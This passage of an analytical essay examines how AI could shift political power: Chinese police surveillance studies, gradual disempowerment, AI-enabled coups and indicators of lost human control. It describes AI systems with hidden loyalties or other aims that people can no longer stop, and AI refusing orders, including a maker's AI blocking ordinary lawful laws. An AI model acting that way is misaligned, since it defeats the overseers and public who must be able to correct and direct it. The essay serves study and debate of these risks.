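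Local police bought more of the software after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The rise was about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations when the economists counted only unrest that local weather helped to explain, which makes it more likely that the unrest caused the purchases.

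It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places that bought the most AI were the ones expecting unrest. The economists therefore looked at days when weather and events elsewhere made protest more likely, and compared how much unrest followed in places with more and less police AI. An additional standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of these conditions on unrest by about a quarter, though the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run local government.

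Where police had bought both high-resolution cameras and facial recognition, weather that favors protest had less than half its usual effect on unrest. The cameras alone did not reduce unrest. This contrast is some of the best evidence that software changed what the cameras could do.

The study also found that a year after buying the software, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. Both changes would reduce the number of officers who meet protesters face to face. But they affect only new recruits, and the average prefecture (a level of government between county and province) hired 59 a year, so the police forces would change slowly.

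The fifth claim also gets some support. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, the supplier was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression thus helped pay for better AI, which the police could then buy.

The records of unrest come from news reports, which China's government censors. The results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes bias from censorship less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

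### Arrests instead of welfare

Xu tested another part of the argument, whether a government gives its citizens less when it knows more about them. A dictator who cannot tell dangerous opponents from people who merely grumble has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with clinics and pensions. If the dictator can identify the few who are dangerous, arresting them may be cheaper.

Xu tested this using China's Golden Shield Project, which linked population databases with identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras. Some of China's roughly 2,860 counties got the systems before others, so Xu could compare changes in the earlier and later groups.

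Counties with the first phase later spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than the others, depending on the method. After the cameras arrived, a county held about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, compared with an average of 0.13. Where the government had better information, spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly, and there were about 2.4% fewer hospital beds than there would otherwise have been. There was no clear effect on education spending.

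Some of these results are hard to attribute to surveillance. Cotton production was about 12% lower in counties with the new cameras, but urbanization is a more likely cause. The difference in political prisoners had disappeared by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the activists or the rest had learned to hide.

Even so, the study supports the idea that governments provided some public services to keep people quiet, and that better information lets them do this with fewer services. It gives less support to the idea that machines replace the people who enforce orders, because local spending on security rose. Surveillance at first gave the police more leads to follow. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, a chapter by Deng, Demes and Chen, likewise describes digital technology as working with grassroots organisations rather than replacing them.

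Studies of ordinary citizens also have mixed results. According to a summary of a talk by Xu in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), digital surveillance deters political participation and can expand quickly without much resistance because people find it unintrusive. But Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that its effect on everyday obedience fades as people get used to being watched.

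The Chinese evidence therefore shows AI strengthening a government that was already authoritarian, not a democracy gradually becoming authoritarian. None of these studies covers a state that could manage without its police.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out how societies respond to technology. In these scenarios, every feedback makes matters worse and the public stays passive. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening, organise, strike and vote, and that countries with different laws adopt technology at different speeds. The examples given include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who won limits on AI in 2023. On this view, people are unlikely to become irrelevant without at least attempting a serious revolt,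 although a more peaceful settlement is also possible.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast that disempowerment will be global and permanent. Resistance has already worked on a small scale, as when some American cities gave up their licence plate readers. Slow-moving organisations give people more time to notice, although Robodebt changed people's position within weeks.

But the historical examples also support the case for gradual disempowerment. The British government put down the machine-breakers with thousands of soldiers, and the writers had leverage because studios still needed scripts. AI might one day supply both the soldiers and the scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to predict and prevent revolt. Jedlička's critique is strongest for the years before such forces exist, when people can still resist and may well do so.

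*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to supply a missing mechanism, in which governments focus on visible crises, neglect slow dangers, lose the experts who could have dealt with those dangers, and then depend on AI. In the paper's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. The mechanism is plausible, but the timelines follow from the equations chosen for the simulation and are not evidence about any real government.

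### Drift or seizure

Others think the more urgent danger is that a few people will deliberately use AI to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that could make this easier: an AI workforce loyal only to the head of an institution, secret loyalties that are built into AI systems and hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems for a small group. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists three routes to power: a military coup, a private automated force, and an elected leader who dismantles the checks on the office.

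This account shares its main premise with gradual disempowerment. *AI-enabled coups* notes in its summary that even dictators today rely on others, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. The first row of the table describes a plotter's situation in a country that has kept 500 officials in the chain, and the last row describes it in a country that has automated most of those jobs. Gradual automation would therefore make it easier to seize power, even if nobody who approved the programs intended that.

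The two accounts differ more over what to do. Davidson and colleagues propose rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A government and a few companies could do all of this within existing institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures against drift, such as human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. But they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the greater the temptation to get round it. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

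Someone who seized power with AI might not keep it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI had other aims, the plotter would have removed the last people able to stop it.

### If the machines refuse

AI systems can refuse orders too, which might restore the check. In the model, protection depends on the chance of each refusal as well as the number of people. If an order needed three independently built AI systems and each refused an outrageous order 90% of the time, all three would comply only once in 1,000 times. That is better protection than 500 officials who each refuse 1% of the time.

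The protection depends on conditions that may not hold. Copies of one model will tend to act the same way, so 500 copies provide roughly as much protection as one official. A government that can choose among three suppliers needs only one to comply, and the chance that at least one does is 27%. The US Department of War did something like this when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI, although OpenAI soon obtained limits of its own. The owner of a model can also retrain it to refuse less, and unlike an official, the model has no family or friends to whom the owner must justify this.

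An AI that reliably refused certain orders would raise another problem, because its maker would be deciding which orders a government may carry out. People have reason to want an AI that won't help cancel an election, but less reason to want one that blocks an ordinary tax law its maker dislikes. A legislature could instead write a short list of orders that government systems must refuse, and let a court check whether they do.

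Citizens may also gain tools. A campaign group can use a language model to read thousands of pages of government contracts, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests in dealings too fast or complicated for them. These tools help only if the government releases the records. They also give citizens knowledge rather than leverage, so a government that no longer needs its citizens could let them read everything without changing what it does.

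### Signs of a threshold

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the threshold at the point where people have lost their influence and cannot realistically regain it. People can stay short of that threshold without supervising every action, as long as they can shape the main objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. By this standard, a ministry might stay short of the threshold even if AI does nearly all the work, or cross it while still employing many people.

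A direct way to test whether the public can still decide to stop using an AI system is to switch it off. An office passes if it can turn off its AI for a week each year and still pay benefits with its remaining staff. Failing once would be a warning. If the office failed every year and stopped holding the test because it was too disruptive, it would be close to the threshold where the public can no longer reverse its decision to use the system.

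A government could also publish the smallest number of people whose cooperation it needs to use each of its most dangerous powers, such as mass arrests, cutting off people's money or firing on a crowd. Based on the model, it would make sense to watch this number well before it becomes small. A fall from 500 to 250 might be acceptable once, but further falls would do more harm. The total number of public employees would be a poor substitute, because an agency may employ thousands of people but need only five to carry out an order.

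Human signatures can mislead in the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that fits human values less well. Each of those teams would still include a person who could sign off on the work. A better sign of human control is how often officials reject the system's proposals and whether rejecting them has any effect.

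The source of public money is easier to measure. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If taxes on AI companies overtook them, the government would depend on those companies for revenue much as oil states depend on oil. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the complexity of legislation, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces.

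The sign most worth watching is whether people can still get an AI system stopped or limited when the officials who run it object. Courts, councils and parliaments have stopped or limited several systems this way in recent years. If a year passed without such a case, that might only mean the systems had improved. It would be much stronger evidence of disempowerment if a court ordered an agency to stop using a system and the agency could not comply, or did not have to.
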